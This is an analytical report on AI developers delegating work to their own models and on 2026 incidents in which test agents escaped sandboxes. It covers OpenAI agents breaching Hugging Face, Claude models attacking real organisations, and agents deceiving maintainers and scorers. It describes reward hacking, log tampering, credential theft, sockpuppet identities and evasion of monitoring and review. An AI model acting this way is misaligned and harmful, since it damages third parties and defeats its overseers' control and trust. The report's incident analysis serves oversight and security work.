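The merged-code series in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has the clearest definition. Merging code means accepting it into the shared code that a company's software runs on. Anthropic released a research preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Within fifteen months, Claude's share of the company's merged code had risen from almost nothing to more than 80%. The later figure is probably too low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line that Claude wrote. Some of the remaining lines also came from other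 automated tools rather than people.

Claims about the share of code written by AI have caused confusion before. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Seven months later, news articles reported him as saying that this had come true at Anthropic, which Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted. Anthropic has since explained that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, which the stricter series leaves out. By September 2026, the company was reporting more than 90% in the filing for its planned stock market listing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the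 filing gives a share of "contributions" without defining the word. The filing also does not make clear how much of the code reached production without human changes. The new figure may continue the stricter series or measure something looser.

Engineers are also producing more code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 and, according to the filing, more than 45 times as much in July to September. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much an eightfold increase in code would raise research output. The gain would be less than eightfold because coding is only part of a researcher's job. But if each line was as good and as concise as before, all the standard economic models he tried implied that coding agents had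 more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

Research is harder to count than code. The index that Anthropic published in September 2026 uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Raj's *AI is now building AI* gives the definitions. At "collaborates", AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The word "leads" suggests more authority than this definition gives, because somebody who leads a project has usually had some say in choosing it. At the top level, AI works with no human involved. Anthropic placed more than 90% of the work it measured at "collaborates" or above, but none at the top level. The share of the work that Claude led rose from almost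 none to a quarter in six months.

The share of American firms using AI rose by only about four percentage points in eight months, according to Census figures. These figures measure how many firms use AI, while the developers' figures measure how much of the work AI does. The Census counts a firm that drafts a few letters with a chatbot the same as one whose agents write most of its software, and Anthropic would have counted as a user long before Claude wrote much of its code. A fair comparison would need the share of work that AI does at banks, hospitals or factories over the same months. The Census figures do suggest that the pace inside one AI company is a poor guide to the pace in the wider economy, and vice versa.

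### Why a developer can move faster

A developer gets each of its models first. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it does with its other leading models. Its engineers also work alongside the people who can fix any faults they find in the tool, and they are skilled users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject. People who train models should therefore be able to hand over larger jobs than most users can, and should also notice more of the errors.

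Developers don't need outside approval to hand over their own work to AI. Even California's law requires large developers to report on internal use but not to get permission for it. A developer can let an agent edit its training code the same day someone there decides to.

Competition gives developers a motive to hand over work quickly. In its filing, Anthropic argues that the computing power it devotes to internal use compounds its gains and strengthens its "leadership position". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. In April 2026, the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock-based pay, for the first time. Anthropic also warns in the filing that using AI to build later models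 could pose a considerable safety risk. It believes its safety work will let it manage that risk and get "substantially more leverage" from Claude than it does today, so it evidently plans to delegate more.

A model can also build up a track record quickly in software, because much code passes or fails its tests within minutes, whereas a factory may wait months to learn whether a new process works. Anthropic counted Claude Code as successful on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Over the previous year, staff had corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often. This fits the claim about order fairly well, since Anthropic gave Claude more work as it improved. The trial was short because the evidence came in fast.

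But the record mostly shows whether the code worked, which is little evidence of the model's aims. Much of the record also belongs to earlier models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, citing a METR investigation published in November, that the models behind Anthropic's recent gains were unreleased. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Staff polled in October about how much the best internal model helped them were probably describing one that was a few months old at most. They seem to trust Claude as a line of products, so they can give a new version its predecessor's responsibilities from the start.

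### How much people still do

Most of these figures come from the company that benefits from them. Infobae notes that Anthropic admits in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics, and quotes a trade publication's remark that the code figure also advertises Claude Code. Anthropic's models made the ratings for the research index, and a Claude model judged whether the coding sessions had succeeded. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. If Claude overrates work like its own, both measures are too high. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees. Those evaluators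 could check a sample of the ratings by hand.

The figures may also be biased downwards, since a low figure is convenient for a company assessing risk. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research and development fully, and supported this with a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) replied that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

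The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR on much of the assessment.

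Anthropic staff told METR that AI advanced research mainly by helping people, not by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Other figures are consistent with this. Engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. In informal polls, employees thought the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considered this very weak evidence. Yet the models were improving only about twice as fast as before. A gap this large suggests that much of the work Anthropic has handed over to AI was not what had been limiting its progress.

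An October 2026 Anthropic study of its own workforce found that agents' combined working hours had passed those of employees in March. But the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and the share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

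Evidence from outside Anthropic is similar. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the work's original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and developers have since released stronger models, but they suggest that an agent can do all the programming for a study without reaching conclusions that researchers accept.

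### A model that lost its access and got it back

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn and later restored internal access to a long-horizon model, which is built to work on a task for a long time without help. The model had posted something publicly without authorisation. OpenAI's response is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect from the owners of their paperclip-fetching robot. The withdrawal is some evidence that a developer can still reverse a decision to trust an agent.

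The order of events is less reassuring, because the model had a way to reach the public before OpenAI knew whether it would stay within its instructions. In a cautious trial, OpenAI would have found that out somewhere the model could not post anything. An unwanted post is a fairly minor harm, though it is hard to take back once people have read it. The same mistake with a password or another company's systems would have been more serious.

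Restoring access requires a harder judgement than withdrawing it, because the developer has to believe either that the model will now behave differently or that new restrictions will hold if it doesn't. Passing the same tests as before the incident is poor evidence for either belief, since those tests failed to predict the incident. Staff who have lost a useful tool will want it back, and a company racing its rivals has reason to agree. OpenAI made both decisions about its own model, and did not have to satisfy any customer or regulator before restoring access. This does not mean that it restored access too soon.

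### Writing, choosing and approving

Writing code is the part of AI development that companies have most clearly handed over to AI. People now write a small fraction of the merged code at Anthropic and a minority of the new code at Google. This change happened quickly, contrary to the claim that organisations extend trust slowly, even if AI systems became skilled at coding before companies gave them responsibility for it.

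People still set most of the research direction. Anthropic found that in a typical Claude Code session, the person makes most decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. In an Anthropic project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, AI agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers working for about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

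Claude's judgement about smaller choices is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction and asked models for a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So researchers would be unwise to let Claude choose for them in general, but they might reasonably ask it for advice when they are stuck. Even advice can shift the direction of research, because if an agent proposes the experiments, runs them and summarises the results, the person who picks the next project is choosing from a list the agent largely wrote.

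Approval is harder to classify because both people and software do it. Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's work, and a Claude reviewer also checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer is a useful extra check on honest mistakes but a weaker one on misalignment, because a reviewer that resembles the model that wrote the code may share its blind spots or, in the worst case, its aims.

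Human review has not kept up with the volume of code, and Anthropic says it has become a bottleneck. According to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian report on the October workforce study, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week in some teams. Few engineers can spare that much time, so some are presumably approving work they have only partly read.

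Software already makes nearly all the decisions about whether an agent may take a particular action. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Business Today puts the flagged records at one or two in every thousand, so people saw at most about one record in a million. The number passed to people each week had not changed since April, although the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

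Anthropic has handed over much of its code approval to an automated reviewer. This is partly because the reviewer earned trust when the company tested it against old bugs, but staff also checked less because they had far more output than they could read. An agent with no say over research direction could still leave a backdoor in its developer's code, since it already has permission to write the code and would only need a reviewer to miss the flaw.

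## OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic gives its coding agents wide access because their work requires it, but OpenAI meant the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to have very little. OpenAI was testing them on computers with no direct internet connection and had given them no credentials for any other company's systems. The agents themselves obtained nearly all the access they used in the attack.

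### The test

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI explains in its technical report of August 2026 that it ran the test without the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work. It wanted to see the most its models could do, so it could decide what safeguards they needed.

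Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers also use, though with more safeguards. The other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI kept separate from its other systems. The agent could run programs there and install software packages from a store that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. But they all used the same store, which was connected to the internet so that it could fetch packages.

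Many of the tasks may have had no solution. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An agent given an impossible task could only fail or cheat, and OpenAI had trained the research model to keep trying.

### Two months of warnings

The trouble began during training on May 12, when an agent that could not find a file left a note in the package store asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became a message board. By May 26, agents had used the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time, but the people who later handled the security response did not understand its importance.

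On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff said the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store, and OpenAI discovered how much control the agents had. It rebuilt the store, which erased the message board, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

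Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several signs that the models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs. It fixed the flaw it had found and reported it to the store's maker. But it treated the event as a weakness in one piece of software, and then gave the same kinds of agent the same test with a rebuilt version of that software.

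### The attack

Agents reached the internet again on July 8 and set up a new message board that evening. The fullest account of what they did there is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the board and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

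On July 9, agents took control of a sandbox that someone else was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company. This gave them a base outside OpenAI. The next day, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face account credentials publicly exposed on the internet and posted them to the board.

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other developers. Early on July 11, an agent extracted internal credentials from a Hugging Face server, and by late afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's machines. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one machine to administrator-level access to several clusters. They copied private source code on July 13, the day Hugging Face shut them out.

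By then the attack had slowed. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them, but they don't know what it was.

### Disclosure and response

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack included more than 17,000 recorded events. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

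OpenAI found the connection because agents were also breaking into its own systems. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity around the package store. Agents running another unreleased model had found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. Agents went on to take over a cluster of OpenAI's research machines and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

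OpenAI stopped the test and, by July 25, had halted all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. In August it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and alignment work during the pause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the pause lasted two weeks and the large run began on August 28.

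The pause shows that a leading developer can stop work on its most valuable models when it is worried enough, even at "significant cost". But OpenAI paused after the damage was done, and it decided for itself when the new safeguards were good enough to resume work.

### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. Greenblatt (2026) put the time at four hours in a summary for Redwood Research. The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks.

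They did not, because some of them had read the paper that describes ExploitGym. The paper led them to expect that the scorer, the software that marks the test, would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They spent the next several days looking for a way to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. For about 60%, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. About two thirds of the 100 also showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The difference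 matters because an agent trying to defeat a scorer it cannot see has a reason to keep collecting access even after it has found an answer.

An attack like this can happen without any intent to harm. On the day OpenAI made its role public, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, The Record reported. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who had helped investigate the attack as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

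But the agents often recognised that they were doing something they shouldn't. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as permission and carried on. Some agents raised their worries on the message board, as if the other agents had the authority to settle them. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none tried to.

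The agents also tampered with the record of their actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain false entries, though as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the scorer and gave very little thought to deceiving people. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but a false record still misleads the people who read it.

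OpenAI traced some of these habits to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program it could not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board existed.

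The investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The totals for agents and messages are fairly reliable, since the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. The breakdown of motives is less reliable because they did not have time to check it carefully.

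### The access OpenAI gave and the access the agents took

The permissions OpenAI had approved were a poor guide to what its agents could do.

| Kind of access | What OpenAI granted | What agents obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | A sandbox with ordinary programming tools | A sandbox rented from Modal, Hugging Face servers and an OpenAI research cluster |
| Networks | Packages from an internal store | The internet and Hugging Face's private network |
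| Credentials | A shared login for the store, withdrawn in early July | Administrator rights over the store, Hugging Face user accounts, and keys to Hugging Face's cloud services, databases, code and staff messaging |
| Other agents | No contact | A message board and a way to share files |
| Time to work | Up to several days, with very large budgets for reasoning | The results of other agents' work |

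Giving the agents so much time seems to have mattered a good deal. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find the board, and the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed there. The board then let agents continue work that others had begun. A later section discusses this effect of having many agents.

The agents had a connection to a shared service and enough skill and time to exploit its flaws. They carried out the attack without copying their own weights out of OpenAI, choosing any research projects or winning the trust of the staff, and they had no approved authority over anything important.

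### The damage

OpenAI's report establishes that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They took some private data and many credentials, and copied part of the data into public datasets on Hugging Face. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change into the main version, but nobody merged it. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

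The attack was serious for a company that stores other people's work, but the harm falls far below the thresholds in the California statute. No one has reported an injury. OpenAI's report does not estimate the cost of the damage, but rebuilding servers and replacing credentials is very unlikely to have cost close to a billion dollars.

The agents' conduct comes closer to meeting the statute's definition than the damage does, because the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

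It is uncertain how easily the harm could have been larger. The agents held keys to production databases and could create new processes on Hugging Face's clusters. A human attacker with the same access could presumably have destroyed data or tampered with files that many other developers download, but the agents had no use for either. The agent that proposed a code change even labelled it "do not merge", although Wijk and colleagues read the label as an attempt to make a malicious change look harmless.

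### What a sceptic can say

The incident gives some support to the view that AI does harm only when it has power in the world. The agents harmed nobody outside OpenAI until they reached the internet. If the package store had not been connected to the internet, the incident would have stayed on OpenAI's own machines. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it within days.

OpenAI's list of remedies includes least privilege, separate networks and strong authentication, all of which security staff recommended long before anyone worried about AI agents. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. Anthropic had a similar gap in its monitoring in April. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that,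 in the same test, agents attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they had the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. These results come from OpenAI's own experiments after the attack, but they make it plausible that ordinary precautions would have prevented it.

This account does not explain why a company with so much to lose did not take those precautions. OpenAI restarted the tests even though it had seen agents reach the internet in May and take over the store in June. A sceptic can blame carelessness and call for liability and better security, which is close to the position Narayanan and Kapoor now take. But then the safety of internal use depends on how careful the developer is, and keeping a model unreleased provides little protection by itself.

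Hugging Face contained the attack itself, which is also a problem for the sceptic. OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. A company with weaker security might have taken much longer to notice the attack, and OpenAI could not have warned it.

### What a critic can say

For those who worry about internal use, the most important fact is that the model behind most of the attack was never going to have customers, yet it still reached systems outside OpenAI. The agents acquired the means to do damage while OpenAI was still measuring what they could do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give a system such means only after it has proved itself in small matters.

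The incident also shows that an agent can seek power only as a means to another goal. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they collected credentials, computers and allies because these seemed useful for passing it. Someone who checked the agents' reasoning only for signs of ambition would have missed the danger. The agents also gained access nobody had given them. This is evidence against the plan of withholding power from AI, though it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had guarded that access well.

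The critic has more difficulty explaining why so much access led to so little damage. This was partly because the agents had a narrow aim, and Hugging Face turned out not to serve it. One of the main coordinators seems to have lost interest once other agents found no sign that Hugging Face hosted any part of the test. Some agents also showed restraint. One that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines decided not to because of the "huge ethical risks", though it kept using stolen credentials. When another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, a fellow attacker vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). It is hard to say how far this restraint would have gone, and the independent investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

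A catastrophe would therefore need something this case lacked, either an aim that destruction would serve or careless handling of something fragile, such as the controls of a hospital or a power grid. The incident shows that agents can reach another company's production systems without such an aim, but it provides little evidence about how likely they are to acquire one.

The setting was also unusual. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software, switched off the safeguards against doing so and set some of them tasks that nobody could complete. Most internal work is nothing like this, which is a fair reason not to treat the attack as typical. But on May 8, an agent in training had already tried and failed to get past the same package store to the internet during a task that involved no hacking. It had been told to fill in a spreadsheet and could not open the files it needed.

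## Other test and internal agents that reached outside systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face first had to break out of a closed test. As far as anyone has disclosed, most of the other agents that entered outside systems in 2026 already had internet access, which someone had either given them on purpose or left open by mistake. Their cases are better evidence of what an agent does with ordinary internet access when its task goes badly.

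### Claude and an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The search had missed an earlier case from January, which Anthropic found in August and disclosed in September. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

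Irregular, a company that builds security tests, had made the exercises. Each agent had to retrieve a flag from a machine in a fictional setting. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not put any system off limits. The models had their safety training but not their usual cyber safeguards. Each agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

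In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to quit, but the command to quit did not work, and it tried seven more times. In the meantime, it entered a third party's machine, found a password in a file and used it to become an administrator. It also collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the agent used up its computing allowance.

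Opus 4.7 spent most of its session failing to find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows. In the most aggressive run it downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. The model described the company as real in its reasoning but assumed, without checking, that it was part of the exercise.

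Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the session trying to open the accounts it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security tools removed it, about an hour after it appeared. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of those companies' systems leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

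The fourth agent was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It lost its target because the test machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. It then scanned roughly 9,000 other addresses, concluded that other machines on its network were part of the exercise, and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

In July, Anthropic said these events were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and had believed it. By the end of August, Anthropic was describing two alignment problems as well as the operational one. In September, it said it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

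It had changed its mind because of experiments in which it restarted a model partway through an incident, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of it. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly said that the systems were real for about 1% of its actions. Stronger evidence that they were real made Mythos 5 more likely to say that it might do harm, but it went ahead about as often. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of the reruns. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, and 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier.

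The configuration error therefore explains how the agents reached real companies but not why they kept going. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both, but its pre-release audits had not shown that they could be this severe.

The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign, also looks less encouraging now. When the company replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when Anthropic gave it a permitted way to abandon a broken task, the model used it every time, within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had been trying to quit all along. A working way to quit might have been enough to prevent some of this harm.

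### A search for health statistics

On June 18, an OpenAI agent entered a non-public part of an Australian government website, though OpenAI had not asked it to hack anything. According to GeekWeek's *Jest pierwszy znany przypadek ataku AI na instytucję rządową*, a Polish report, the agent was taking an internal test of web research and had to find information on public spending on medicines and health care. It tried several sites, including the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia. That site blocked its requests at first, but the agent kept trying and got past the restrictions.

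Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the OpenAI model's access to the Medicare portal a "hack". Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the portal is meant to give anyone health statistics without a login. OpenAI says its model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which would be more serious because an agent that can write to a server may be able to damage it. Investigators were still examining that allegation in late September, and OpenAI's published account did not confirm it. Neither side has found evidence that the agent saw any patient's records.

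The damage was slight, but the case is more relevant to everyday internal use than anything in Anthropic's tests. An employee might give an agent the same task on any working day. The task required internet access, which OpenAI had deliberately provided, but the agent did not have permission to try to get around a refusal.

Citing the New York Times, the Greek report *Νέο καμπανάκι για την ΤΝ* (Reporter.gr) says OpenAI agents also tried to get into a digital library at the University of New Mexico and the website Data USA without being told to. Australian authorities checked three other public bodies that agents had visited, and GeekWeek reports that the agents seem to have seen only public information there.

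OpenAI noticed the Medicare activity in August while looking through its records for misaligned behaviour. It told Services Australia on September 10, in a message to the agency's general mailbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts reveal delays within the Australian government too.

### AISI's live-internet runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. This incident should be considered separately from the others because AISI is not a developer and had chosen the conditions. AISI wanted to know what the models could do in the hands of a capable attacker, so it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

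AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, or about 8%, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not independent evidence.

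That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* adds that the agent described the code as an accidental leftover and had a second invented identity vouch for this story. A member of the public ran some of the agent's code inside an isolated container, where the agent briefly had full control, looked for credentials and found none.

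In another part of the incident, an agent left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. These agents used a public website, whereas OpenAI's agents had built their message board inside OpenAI's own package store.

On July 28, three days after the activity began, general network monitoring alerted AISI's security staff to unusual data leaving a test machine. Nobody was watching the test itself as it ran. The staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an attentive human.

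The test was partly to blame. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI writes in its technical paper, in a passage Willison quotes, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Given Anthropic's experience, an agent's own statements on that point deserve little weight either way.

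### Where the access came from

| Agent | Task | Internet connection | Outside systems and damage | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Hacking exercise | Open by mistake | A third party's machine: administrator access, one person's data read | Anthropic's second search, August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking exercise | Open by mistake | A company's web application: credentials and user data taken, an account deleted | Anthropic's first search, July |
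| Claude Mythos 5 | Hacking exercise | Open by mistake | Package ran on 15 systems, and the agent entered one security company's database | Anthropic's first search, July |
| Anthropic research model | Hacking exercise | Open by mistake | One company's systems: files downloaded | Anthropic's first search, July |
| OpenAI agent, June 18 | Research on health spending | Given on purpose | Medicare statistics portal: non-public file names and aggregate statistics | OpenAI's review, August |
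| Agents in 10 AISI runs, July 25–28 | Hacking exercise | Given on purpose | GitHub and its users: attempted attack on an open-source project, no known harm | AISI's network monitoring, July 28 |

In all six rows, the people in charge supplied the connection, deliberately or not, and the agent obtained everything else. None of the three organisations had issued credentials for the outside systems the agents entered. The agents in Anthropic's tests got theirs from weak passwords, an exposed web page, an unprotected file and a careless scanner. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, MyJoyOnline reports.

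Least privilege therefore protects the developer more than it protects outsiders. Giving agents few passwords protects the systems of the company and its partners, but an agent with a network connection can still look for outsiders whose passwords are easy to guess. For harm outside the developer, network access seems to matter most, because agents can often use it to get credentials.

Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is probably right, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that known precautions do much to reduce the risk. But isolation is practical only for tasks that don't need the internet, which include most hacking exercises but not web research. A developer can still limit which sites an agent visits and whether it can send anything or only read. AISI is now building such controls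 into its hacking exercises and says it will justify internet access case by case. Even a strict limit on sending might not have stopped the Medicare agent from reading files that the portal was supposed to withhold.

External defences had mixed results. PyPI removed the malicious package quickly, and the open-source maintainer did their job. But the two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions by Anthropic's model until the company told them.

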